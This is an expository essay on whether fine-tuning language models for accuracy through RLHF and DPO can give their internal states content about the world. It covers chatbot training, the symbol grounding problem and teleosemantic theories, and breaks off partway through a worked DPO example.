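# Can fine-tuning for accuracy and helpfulness give a language model's internal states content about the world?

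## The question, and how chatbots are trained

If you ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra". The answer is correct, and anyone who reads it takes the word to stand for a city. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside the chatbot also stands for that city. Some think that some of the chatbot's internal states are about the city. Others think that these states are only about the word "Canberra" and the words that tend to appear near it, and that only human readers connect the word to the city.

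Both views fit the same answer, but they disagree about what would make the chatbot's internal state mistaken. If the parliament moved to Sydney overnight, before anyone had written about it, a state about the seat of government would become wrong, while a state only about which words follow which in the text people have produced so far would be as accurate as before. Philosophers call what a state is about its *content*, and a state's content determines what would make it correct or incorrect.

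Companies build chatbots by training a model to predict text, then training it further to be accurate, helpful and harmless. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this further training, or fine-tuning, can give a model's internal states content about the world, even if the model has only taken in and produced text. Critics answer that the training rewards only text, or that it rewards what human judges believe, which is not always true.

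### Inside the model

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Text enters as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how this vector starts out generic and changes from layer to layer as the network mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. For example, "capital" starts with the same vector in a question about Australia as in a question about a bank loan, but the two vectors differ in later layers. The network then outputs a probability for every token on the fixed list. The system picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has an answer.

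An internal state is a pattern of activation partway through this process, and one can treat it as a vector too. It lasts only while the model is processing the text. Training changes the weights, which otherwise stay the same from one conversation to the next, and the new weights produce different internal states in response to the same question. None of the training methods below edits an internal state directly. So if fine-tuning "selects" certain internal states, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, it has to do so by changing the weights.

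### From text predictor to chatbot

For *pre-training*, developers gather websites, books, articles and computer code into one body of text, often trillions of words long. Most of the people who wrote this text did not intend to train anything. At each point in the text, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90 percent and about 2.3 for 10 percent. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights very slightly to reduce the loss.

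This score doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Training on a web page containing the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia pushes the weights towards "Sydney", just as training on an atlas pushes them towards "Canberra". People get this fact right more often than not, which helps the model learn to predict "Canberra".

The result is a base model, which continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says that a base model "does not answer you". After a question about the capital of Australia, it may well produce another about the capital of Brazil, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

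*Supervised fine-tuning* deals with that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and unusually detailed account of how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and trained GPT-3 on a set of roughly 13,000 prompts. The scoring at this stage is the same as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), describing a more recent training recipe, notes that supervised fine-tuning still uses the next-token loss. The model is still imitating text, but now somebody has written that text as an example of how to answer.

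Judgments of better and worse come in with *preference tuning*. The OpenAI contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not train the chatbot on these rankings directly. They first trained a *reward model*, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, higher for answers that the raters would probably prefer. For each pair, the loss is

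−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the one the rater passed over, r the number that the reward model gives, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal numbers for the two answers amount to even odds on which one a rater will prefer. A gap of 1 amounts to about 73 percent, a gap of 2 to about 88.

The chatbot then wrote answers to each of about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept the chatbot close to its earlier, supervised version, because long training against a reward model tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. No person needs to read the answers in this last step, since the reward model stands in for the raters. The whole procedure is called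 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A related method that uses less compute, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

The usual formula for what raters should prefer is "helpful, honest and harmless". For Ouyang and colleagues, a helpful model helps users with their task, an honest one does not make things up or mislead them, and a harmless one does no physical, psychological or social harm. They could not measure honesty, because that would have meant comparing the model's output with its beliefs, and they had no way of finding out what it believed. So they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true.

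InstructGPT was more accurate than GPT-3 on two measures. On tasks like summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source, it made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. This measures accuracy about a text rather than about the world. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. However, the contractors' instructions put helpfulness first when they were producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The contractors also agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons, so the reward model was learning from people who often differed.

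Developers have changed their training methods a good deal since 2022. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems repeat the training cycle with fresh preference data and updated reward models. The human feedback can also be indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe in which "RLHF" means training against a reward model that someone else had already released, with no new human labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the preference pairs for the open model OLMo 3 came from a heuristic and another 125,000 from the judgments of a GPT model. Many developers now add a further stage in which a program checks the outcome, for instance whether the answer to a math problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests.

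At every stage, the inputs, outputs and training data of the models in question are all text. Many current chatbots also take in images, but Coelho Mollo and Millière defend their claim for the harder case of models that use only text.

### The grounding problem

Even before chatbots, people worried that a system might manipulate words correctly without the words being about anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so looking them up never leads to a meaning. Someone who already speaks another language might still work out some meanings, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, but someone learning Chinese as a first language would have nothing to go on. Harnad thought that purely symbolic programs were in that second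 position. People can read meaning into a program's symbols, as they do with the print in a book, but that meaning is "parasitic" on what is in their heads. The symbol grounding problem is how a system could have meaning of its own, without depending on people to interpret it.

Harnad was writing about programs that move symbols around by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. He proposed such networks as part of the solution, because a network could learn to link the names of things to the patterns those things produce on the senses. A language model that handles only text is a neural network, but it has no sensory patterns to link words to, and its training text is like a very large dictionary.

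Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the case against language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one of the two will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to one of them itself. It handles small talk, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear comes after her, and she asks what she can do with a couple of sticks. The octopus fails because it has never had any way to connect the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks.

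Part of this is out of date. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives sensible advice, but that does not show that anything in the chatbot is about bears. An octopus that had studied enough telegrams might also give sensible advice, and one could still ask whether it was thinking about bears or only about the word "bear".

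Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. A base model fits that definition, but a chatbot after preference tuning doesn't obviously fit it, because the raters who supplied the preferences know what a bear is. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of that knowledge reaches the model.

In a blog summary of their paper, both titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for systems that work with vectors. If a language model learns from text alone, they ask, "are its vectors ever about dogs, uranium, elections, or rainstorms?" They answer that some can be, if two conditions hold. The model's internal state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of human writers, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

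"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five meanings of "grounding": referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it stands for, sensorimotor grounding to sensory or motor representations, relational grounding to other words, communicative grounding to what another speaker means, and epistemic grounding to a store of facts. Only referential grounding ends Harnad's merry-go-round, in which symbols are explained only by other symbols. Take a vector that the model produces while answering the question about Australia. The other four kinds of grounding could link it to a photograph of Parliament House, the vector for "parliament", what the user had in mind, or a row in a database of capitals. Each of these is itself about Canberra, if it is about anything, so we would still have to explain how it came to be about Canberra. (Words like "and" may be an exception,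 since their role in inference is arguably all the meaning they have.) Harnad, who thought symbols were grounded through the senses, could reply that a visual image does have a connection with the city. It does, but then the vector is about Canberra because of the image's connection to the city, which is referential grounding.

Even people who reject the rest of the argument tend to accept that referential grounding is the only kind that matters to the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with this but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

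### Understanding, consciousness and the meaning of sentences

This question is narrower than whether a chatbot understands what a capital is. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it does. On their account, a system can have internal states with content without having a mind or grasping language. The standard example in philosophy is a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges. Nobody supposes that the cell understands edges, but many philosophers hold that its activity is about edges and is wrong when an optical illusion triggers it.

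The confusion also runs in the other direction. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting under the blog post, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more elaborate causes change nothing in principle. He is right about the thermometer, but the authors had not said that correlation amounts to understanding, or even that it is enough for content. His objection works only if content requires understanding. Stegemann seems to think it does, but then the cell in the visual cortex would have no content either.

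Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question from whether its states have content. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. The reasons they list include the lack of a living body and of the feedback loops that several theories of consciousness require. Neither a living body nor such feedback is one of the two conditions for content, so someone could be quite sure that a chatbot is not conscious and still think that it has a state about Canberra.

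In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the sentences a chatbot prints have no literal meaning, even though "Canberra" names a city in English. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if a speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, a woman sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. They think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, what she meant by "bat" depends on her intention, even when every listener would naturally understand it differently. When a chatbot prints the same sentence with no intention behind it, they conclude,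 there is no fact about which kind of bat the sentence concerns.

By contrast, several philosophers described by Millière and Buckner hold that a word can refer through a causal chain leading back to the people who first used it, and that a chatbot's words may inherit their reference from the human writing in its training data. On that view, "Canberra" on the screen can refer to Canberra even if nothing inside the model does, much as the name printed in an atlas refers to the city although the atlas has no internal states.

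So a conclusion about the sentences does not settle what the internal states are about. Nor does a conclusion about the internal states settle the question about the sentences, though it could undercut one argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that models lack intentions, partly because of the grounding problem. They argue that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, and so cannot intend to refer to them. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, that argument fails. Models might still lack intentions, because a state can be about a city without being an intention to talk about one.

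## What makes an internal state about something: information, use and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their two conditions from philosophers who were mostly thinking about animals. Since the 1980s these philosophers have tried to explain how a nerve cell in a frog could be about a fly, although the frog has no language and nobody interprets the cell. Their explanation can't appeal to beliefs, intentions or meanings, because those are already about things, so it has to rely on causes, probabilities and history. Their theories are called *teleosemantics*, from the Greek word for purpose, because they derive what a state is about from what it is supposed to do.

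### Information

You can work out a tree's age from its rings. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses tree rings to illustrate a weak kind of information, which is just a change in probability. One thing's being in state F carries information about another thing's being in state G if

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

which means that the probability of G given F differs from the probability of G when you know nothing about F. Suppose that 2 percent of the trees in a forest are 42 years old, but 90 percent of the trees with 42 rings are. Finding 42 rings then raises the probability that a tree is 42 years old from 0.02 to 0.9. Other ring counts go with other ages, so someone who has only ever counted the rings of young trees can apply the same rule to an old one.

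Tree rings cannot be wrong, though. A tree may not grow a ring in a year of severe drought, so a 42-year-old tree may have only 41 rings. If a forester counts them and writes down "41 years", the mistake is the forester's, because the rings are only the result of how the tree grew.

Information also can't settle what a state is about, because a state carries information about many things. In one of Shea's examples, a person's belief that there is milk in the fridge makes it more likely that there is milk in the fridge, but even more likely that the person has been thinking about food. If beliefs were about whatever they correlate with best, this one would not be about milk.

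The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that a state can't be about whatever causes it either, because then nothing could cause it wrongly. For example, Joan usually comes to believe that a cat is present because there is a cat, but one day a small fox causes the same belief. If the belief is about whatever causes it, it is about cats or small foxes, and Joan was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Looking for a stronger correlation makes it worse, because if a cat is 90 percent likely when Joan has the belief and a fox is 5 percent likely, "a cat or a fox" is 95 percent likely.

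### Use

We can narrow down what an internal state is about by asking which information the system uses. Brain cells fire in rhythms, and the offset between two rhythms might carry a lot of information about what an animal is looking at. But as Shea points out, this doesn't matter to someone studying what the brain computes unless other cells can detect the offset and react to it.

The same issue arises in research on language models. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an experiment in which Gurnee and Tegmark gave models the names of historical events and landmarks. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, to recover the dates and places. The probe did so fairly well, and the states for events were arranged roughly by date along a line.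 So the states carried information about time and place. But the probe is a separate program that the researchers added, and its success does not show that the model uses the same information when it answers a question. Williams argues that such a match between a model's states and the world can give the states content only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at some task.

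A system's use of an internal state is not enough to make error possible. If a later part of the system always reacts to the state in a certain way, that is only a fact about what the state causes. It does not establish anything that the state is supposed to do and could fail to do.

### Function

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but hearts are not there to make it. According to the selected-effects account of function, which Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, helped to develop, the difference is a matter of history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and reproduce. The noise contributed nothing. So pumping is the function of a heart, including a heart that has stopped. (A heart that came together by chance, with no history, would have no function on this view.)

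Here, a thing is "supposed to" do whatever earlier members of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. The phrase doesn't imply an obligation, and a thing can be supposed to do something it rarely does. Sperm are supposed to fertilize eggs, for example, even though very few do.

Only some kinds of history give a thing a function, however. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Critics replied with the example of a gas hose that springs a leak and poisons everyone who comes to fix it. The leak persists because the escaping gas prevents repairs, but leaking is not the hose's function. Most defenders of the account therefore require a process of selection, such as evolution or some kinds of learning, in which some variants win out over others because of their effects.

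If an internal state has the function of carrying information about something, it can be wrong. It is wrong when it occurs without that thing, because it has then failed to do what it is supposed to do. It might even be wrong most of the time. Prey animals such as rabbits bolt at all sorts of noises. Suppose only one of these noises in a hundred comes from a predator. The state that makes a rabbit bolt is still about predators, because escaping in those rare cases is why rabbits have the state.

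### The frog and the pellet

The standard test case is a frog catching a fly. Philosophers simplify the physiology. In Shea's version, light reflected from a passing fly makes a pattern of light and shadow on the frog's retina. The pattern excites an array of retinal nerve cells, each tied to one location in front of the frog. The cells inhibit one another, so only one at a time becomes active enough to cross a threshold. When one does, the tongue darts to the location tied to that cell. Usually it catches a fly, which feeds the frog and may help it have more offspring.

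The cell's firing carries information about every step in this chain. It raises the probability of a certain shadow on the retina, a small dark moving thing at that location, a fly there and food there. These probabilities can differ. If flies cause 85 of every 100 firings and drifting seeds cause the other 15, the firing makes a fly 85 percent likely and a small dark moving thing almost certain.

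Natural selection, however, favored the reflex because of the 85 flies, despite the 15 seeds. Ancestral frogs with the reflex did better than frogs without it because their tongues went to where there was food. Snapping at seeds did not help them.

Suppose an experimenter now dangles a small dark pellet on a fine wire. The cell fires, the tongue darts out, and the frog catches something it cannot digest. Its eye, nerve cell and tongue have all worked just as they would have for a fly, so no part of the frog has malfunctioned. But if the cell's function is to get the tongue to food, the frog has still made an error, because the cell fired when there was no food, and food is what made such firings useful in the past.

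### Three accounts of the frog

Ruth Millikan would agree about the pellet. On her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has adapted to each other. The frog's visual system is the producer, and the mechanism that moves its tongue is the consumer. The signal is about whatever it had to match for the consumer to perform its function on the past occasions that kept the consumer in existence. The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and it succeeded when there was food where the signal sent the tongue. So the signal is about frog food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

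In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same reasoning to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, and monkeys that hear the snake call look down. The eagle call is true when looking up is the right thing to do for survival.

This approach also covers signals that have never occurred before. The angle of a honeybee's dance shows other bees which way to fly for nectar, relative to the sun. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees, a dance at that angle would be about nectar in the corresponding direction, because evolution favored the general rule linking angles to directions. Language models would need a similar rule, since most of the vectors they produce are new.

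Karen Neander thought that the frog is right about the pellet. On her account, the signal's content depends on what the visual system evolved to respond to, and the system responds to something when that thing causes it to go into a certain state. Frogs' eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and evolution can't have favored a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the signal means that there is something small, dark and moving, which is true of a pellet on a wire. The signal can still be wrong, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand or even at its own limbs.

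The cell responds to both the object and its shadow on the retina. Neander argues that the signal is about the object because the visual system evolved to respond to shadows *as a means of* responding to objects, and not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski invented a story that illustrates the disagreement. The kimus are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy being in. These kimus climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Their predators, the snorfs, hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Modern kimus may never have seen a snorf, and they would run to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorfs. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the brain state is about red. Neander's theory implies the same, but Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorfs this way". Shea sides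 with Millikan and gives little weight to intuitions about imaginary animals, especially as it is hard not to picture the kimus consciously enjoying the color.

Shea has a stronger argument than intuition for his view of the frog. We talk about representations to explain why animals succeed and fail. If a toad, which hunts in much the same way, moved to a place full of small dark moving things that were not food, it would do badly. On Neander's account, every one of its signals there would be correct, so misrepresentation could not explain its failure. Neander, however, was explaining how a toad picks out its prey with the senses it has. Shea's question about success and failure seems more relevant to a chatbot that gives a wrong answer.

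### Shea and learning from feedback

Shea's own theory begins with what the whole system achieves. He looks for an outcome, such as catching flies, that the system brings about in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Some process must also have stabilized the outcome, which is to say that the system produces it now partly because of what came of producing it before. Then he asks how the system manages it. If the explanation is that an internal state correlates with some condition in the world, and that processing inside the system takes advantage of the correlation, then the state is about that condition. (Correlation is not the only relation a system can exploit. The pattern of connections between a rat's "place cells" mirrors the layout of its surroundings, much as a map does, and the rat can use it to plan a route.)

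Unlike Millikan, he does not require a separate consumer. In a brain, signals run forwards, backwards and sideways, and it is often hard to say which part is consuming what.

Shea allows three processes to do the stabilizing: natural selection, learning from feedback, and an organism's own survival, as when a bacterium tumbles away from a harmful chemical and so lives to tumble again. He also counts what a designer built a system to do, but not as a source of meaning that is independent of minds. A language model is not an organism and does not have offspring, so learning is the obvious candidate for giving it functions of Shea's kind that don't come from its designers. His definition allows for this, because it restricts the survival clause to organisms but applies the learning clause to any system.

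In one of his examples, a person in an experiment learns to press F on a keyboard when one image appears and J when another does, and earns points that are exchanged for money. Pressing F is not an evolved behavior, but the person does it now because it earned points a few minutes ago, and this is enough to give the behavior a function. The feedback need not be good for the learner. When a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centers, the habit acquires a new function even though it doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce.

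Other teleosemantic theories also allow for learning, but some of them trace the function back to evolution. On Millikan's account, a baby's ability to recognize its father can get its function from a mechanism that evolved to keep track of people by their faces. Shea objects that this works only where the learning mechanism has a specific job. Suppose you hear a loon, a water bird with a distinctive song, often enough to complete the song in your head. The mechanism that learned the song evolved to find patterns of any kind, so evolution does not settle whether the new state in your brain is about loons, this particular loon or a pattern of sound. If you then began to act on the state, feedback on the results could settle it.

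A chatbot's pre-training resembles listening to the loon, and its preference tuning resembles acting on what one has heard and getting feedback. The comparison is inexact because pre-training also scores every prediction, though only for whether it matches the next token. Still, it shows why someone who doubts that a base model has states about the world might think differently about a chatbot. Before Shea, Millikan and Fred Dretske also allowed that learning through reward can create functions directly.

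Coelho Mollo and Millière describe training as selecting internal states. In Shea's theory, however, feedback stabilizes what the whole system does, and an internal state gets its content by helping to explain how the system does it. On his view, then, the state about Canberra would have content if training reinforced a way of answering and the state helps to explain why the answers succeed, even if training did not select that state individually.

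### What a trained network would need

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, says that cognitive scientists posit representations to explain how a human, animal or artificial system performs a task. Theories of what makes an internal state about something therefore need not be limited to animals, but they would set different conditions for the vector that a chatbot computes while answering "Canberra" to be about something.

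Millikan's account would require a producer and a consumer within the network. One could treat the earlier layers as producing the vector and the later layers as consuming it, fitted to each other by training. The later layers would also need a function that they can perform properly only if the vector matches how things are in Australia. If their function is just to make the next token probable, the vector only has to match the usual wording.

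Neander's theory is the hardest for a model that works only with text to satisfy, and she offered it only for perception. The vector responds to the words in the prompt. She could allow that it responds to something further away by responding to words, as the frog's cell responds to flies by responding to shadows. But the frog's cell fires or falls silent as flies come and go, whereas Canberra remained the capital of Australia throughout training. If the capital moved tomorrow, the same prompt would still produce the same vector. It is hard to see how training could have favored sensitivity to the city's status rather than to words.

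Considering a range of states, as with the tree rings, also helps Shea's account deal with facts that never change, even though nothing can raise the probability of something already certain. Across many questions about capitals, one vector occurs with Canberra, another with Brasília and another with Nairobi, so the vector changes the probability that a given city is the capital of the country in question. Shea would then ask what outcome the feedback stabilized, and whether this correlation directly explains that outcome.

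The word "directly" raises a difficulty. Williams points out that a model's states may match the world only because they match something else that matches the world. Atlases and newspapers put "Canberra" near "capital of Australia" because Canberra is the capital. If the vector's match with the text explains everything the model achieves, its match with the world is a by-product, and the vector is about text. To be about the city, the vector would have to help the model succeed at a task that involves more than producing the expected words, and a model that handles only text does not seem to perform such tasks. Williams tries to answer this challenge, arguing that such models may still represent things in the world, depending on what experiments show.

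### Fly, food or small dark thing?

The debate over whether the frog cell's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing" has a reputation for making no progress. Jerry Fodor argued that the theories have no way to choose. In a pond where all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that snaps at one snaps at the other, so it seems that we can describe what the reflex evolved for however we like. If what a state is about depends on how we describe it, the theory has not shown that meaning exists in nature.

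Shea replies that natural selection is a causal process and that the descriptions are not interchangeable in explaining it. Frogs survived because their prey was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. "Something that improves the frog's chances of reproducing" fails too, because it only restates what we wanted to explain. The shadow on the retina is ruled out because it explains the frog's success only through its connection to the fly. He concedes that "fly" and "flying nutritious object" both remain possible. He thinks nothing in a system as simple as the frog's reflex could decide between them, and that we shouldn't expect it to.

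The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative proposal by Nicholas Agar that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes all the properties that played a causal role. Martínez has argued that it refers to the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together, which would be flies. Shea objects to that sort of view with the example of a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools. Nearly all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the look and smell of the plants. The plant explains why the cues occur together, but the frog needs water, and spawning in a pool outside a pitcher plant would not be a failure. Daniel Dennett thought that the indeterminacy is harmless.

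Coelho Mollo and Millière address determinacy in a footnote. Citing Shea, they say that philosophers' metaphysical worries about it are "misguided" once we see theories of content as scientific, explanatory theories. This seems right about flies and flying food, since a biologist can explain everything the frog does without deciding which of the two it represents. But Shea does not dismiss the problem altogether. He requires any theory of content to deliver contents determinate enough to explain success and failure, and he says that a theory on which every state represents everything the system interacts with would be hopeless.

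A chatbot's internal state might represent that Canberra is the capital, or only that people write that Canberra is the capital. This difference matters in a way that the difference between representing flies and representing flying food does not, because if the parliament moved overnight, only the first claim about Canberra would become false. A footnote about metaphysics can't settle which of the two the state represents, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't rely on it for that. They argue separately that fine-tuning gives some states functions concerning the world.

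Shea suggests a rough test, which is to imagine making each candidate correlation a little stronger. The one that would most improve the system's chances of success is the best candidate for what the state is about. A frog whose cell tracked flies better would eat more flies, while a frog whose cell tracked small dark things in general better would eat more pellets. For a chatbot in training, the test asks whether it would earn more reward if a vector tracked the actual capitals a little better or if it tracked what people write about them a little better. In most cases the reward would be the same, because most of what people write about capitals is true. The test distinguishes them only where the facts and the writing differ, and there the result depends on what the person or program giving the reward can check.

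## The argument from fine-tuning, premise by premise

A rater who cares about accuracy prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is true, however often people write the one or the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière build their argument on this. They don't number their premises, but one can set them out in five steps:

1. Text gives a model's internal states indirect information about the world.
2. Fine-tuning rewards answers for meeting norms, such as accuracy, and whether an answer meets them depends on how the world is.
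3. Training keeps or strengthens internal states according to how much they contribute to reward.
4. States that training keeps because they carry information about the world have the function of carrying it.
5. If a state carries information about something and has the function of carrying it, then the state is about that thing.

If all five premises are true, a fine-tuned chatbot has some internal states that are about the world, even if it has only handled text. The argument doesn't establish which states these are, or how many there are.

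Coelho Mollo and Millière first posted a version of their paper in April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. That preprint relied on RLHF, which they said "measures LLMs against the world", and more speculatively on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. They suggested that a prompt asking for truthful answers might itself set a standard that depends on the world. This idea was weaker because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps and loses nothing as a result. A 2025 revision instead gives two main arguments, one from the later stages of training and a more tentative one from pre-training, and adds DPO as a worked case. The abstract of the version published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026 no longer mentions RLHF. In it, they state the two conditions for content in general terms and argue that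 language models can meet both.

### Uranium at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the first premise with the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any. They know about it from teachers, newspapers and films, and many of the people who told them had never seen any either, but their thoughts are still about uranium. If testimony can connect a person's thoughts to a metal she has never touched, then a lack of direct contact can't be enough to disconnect a language model from it, since the model is a further link in the same chain of testimony.

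Information in Shea's sense can pass through a chain like this, though it usually gets weaker. Suppose that the city writers most often call the capital is the actual capital for 95 percent of countries, and that a model's internal state matches the writers' usual answer for 90 percent of countries. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the state matches the actual capital for at least 85.5 percent of countries (0.95 × 0.9), compared with half a percent for a random pick from a list of 200 capitals. So the state carries a lot of information about which city is the capital, even though the model got it all from text.

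The authors also think that the form of language carries some information about the world. People tend to tell events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for closely related things next to each other. This is a reply to Bender and Koller, who drew a sharp distinction between the form of language and its meaning. It shows that the distinction is less sharp than they thought, but the first premise doesn't need it, since that premise rests mostly on plain statements of fact in the training text.

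Williams raises a difficulty here in a footnote, without trying to settle it. People often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so a state that correlates with the word "coconut" is very weak evidence about whether there is a coconut near the writer. That seems right, and it rules out one simple way of connecting a model to coconuts. But the state about Canberra depends on a correlation, across many countries, between what people assert and what is true, so the writers don't need to be near Canberra. The first premise is therefore safest for stable facts that many people state sincerely, and much less safe for what is happening in a particular place right now.

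Someone might also object that the uranium case makes the model seem too similar to a human reader. A person reading about uranium can build on their experience of handling other metals and feeling heat, while a text-only model has no such experience. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on other people's reports is "a substantial difference from the biological case". But the first premise only claims that the internal states carry information, and they can do that without any experience of metal. Someone who thinks that no state can have content until some states have had direct contact with the world should reject the fifth premise instead.

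Depending on people also doesn't make the model's content "parasitic" in Harnad's sense. A pupil's thoughts about uranium came from her teacher, but they are about uranium whether or not the teacher interprets them. Similarly, a model's state could be about uranium because of what people wrote, without depending on a reader's interpretation.

The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that text can connect a model to the world but finds the account "mechanistically underdescribed". Rhee asks how relations among words become weights and activations that the model can use, for instance to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The complaint is fair, because a chain of testimony explains why information about Paris is available in the text but not how a given vector comes to carry it.

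### Where the world enters the loss

Pre-training alone does not reward truth as such. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is always to predict the next token, from any *ultimate* functions, which are what the model is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens. Describing things accurately could be one of these. Developers also fine-tune for other norms, such as helpfulness, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example isolates accuracy. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. The developers then train a model on these preferences with DPO.

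The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a single pair of answers, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where

- x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the judge preferred and y_l the one that the judge rejected
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, with its current weights θ
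- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer; this is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training, and its weights stay fixed
- β is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference model
- σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, as in the reward model's loss, and log is the natural logarithm.

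The ratios come out of RLHF, which trades off a high reward against staying close to an earlier version of the model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the model that would strike the best balance. For a reward r, that model gives each answer the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

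r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both answers have the same prompt, so the last term cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. If we put this difference into the reward model's loss and replace π* with the model in training, we get the DPO loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls β times the log-ratio an "implicit reward", because it replaces the number a separate reward model would have given.

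Now suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the judge prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". At first the model is identical to the reference model. It gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.5, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other answers. After some training, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 0.1:

| Answer | Before | After | Ratio | Implicit reward after training |
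|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 |
| Sydney (rejected) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × log 0.2 = −0.161 |

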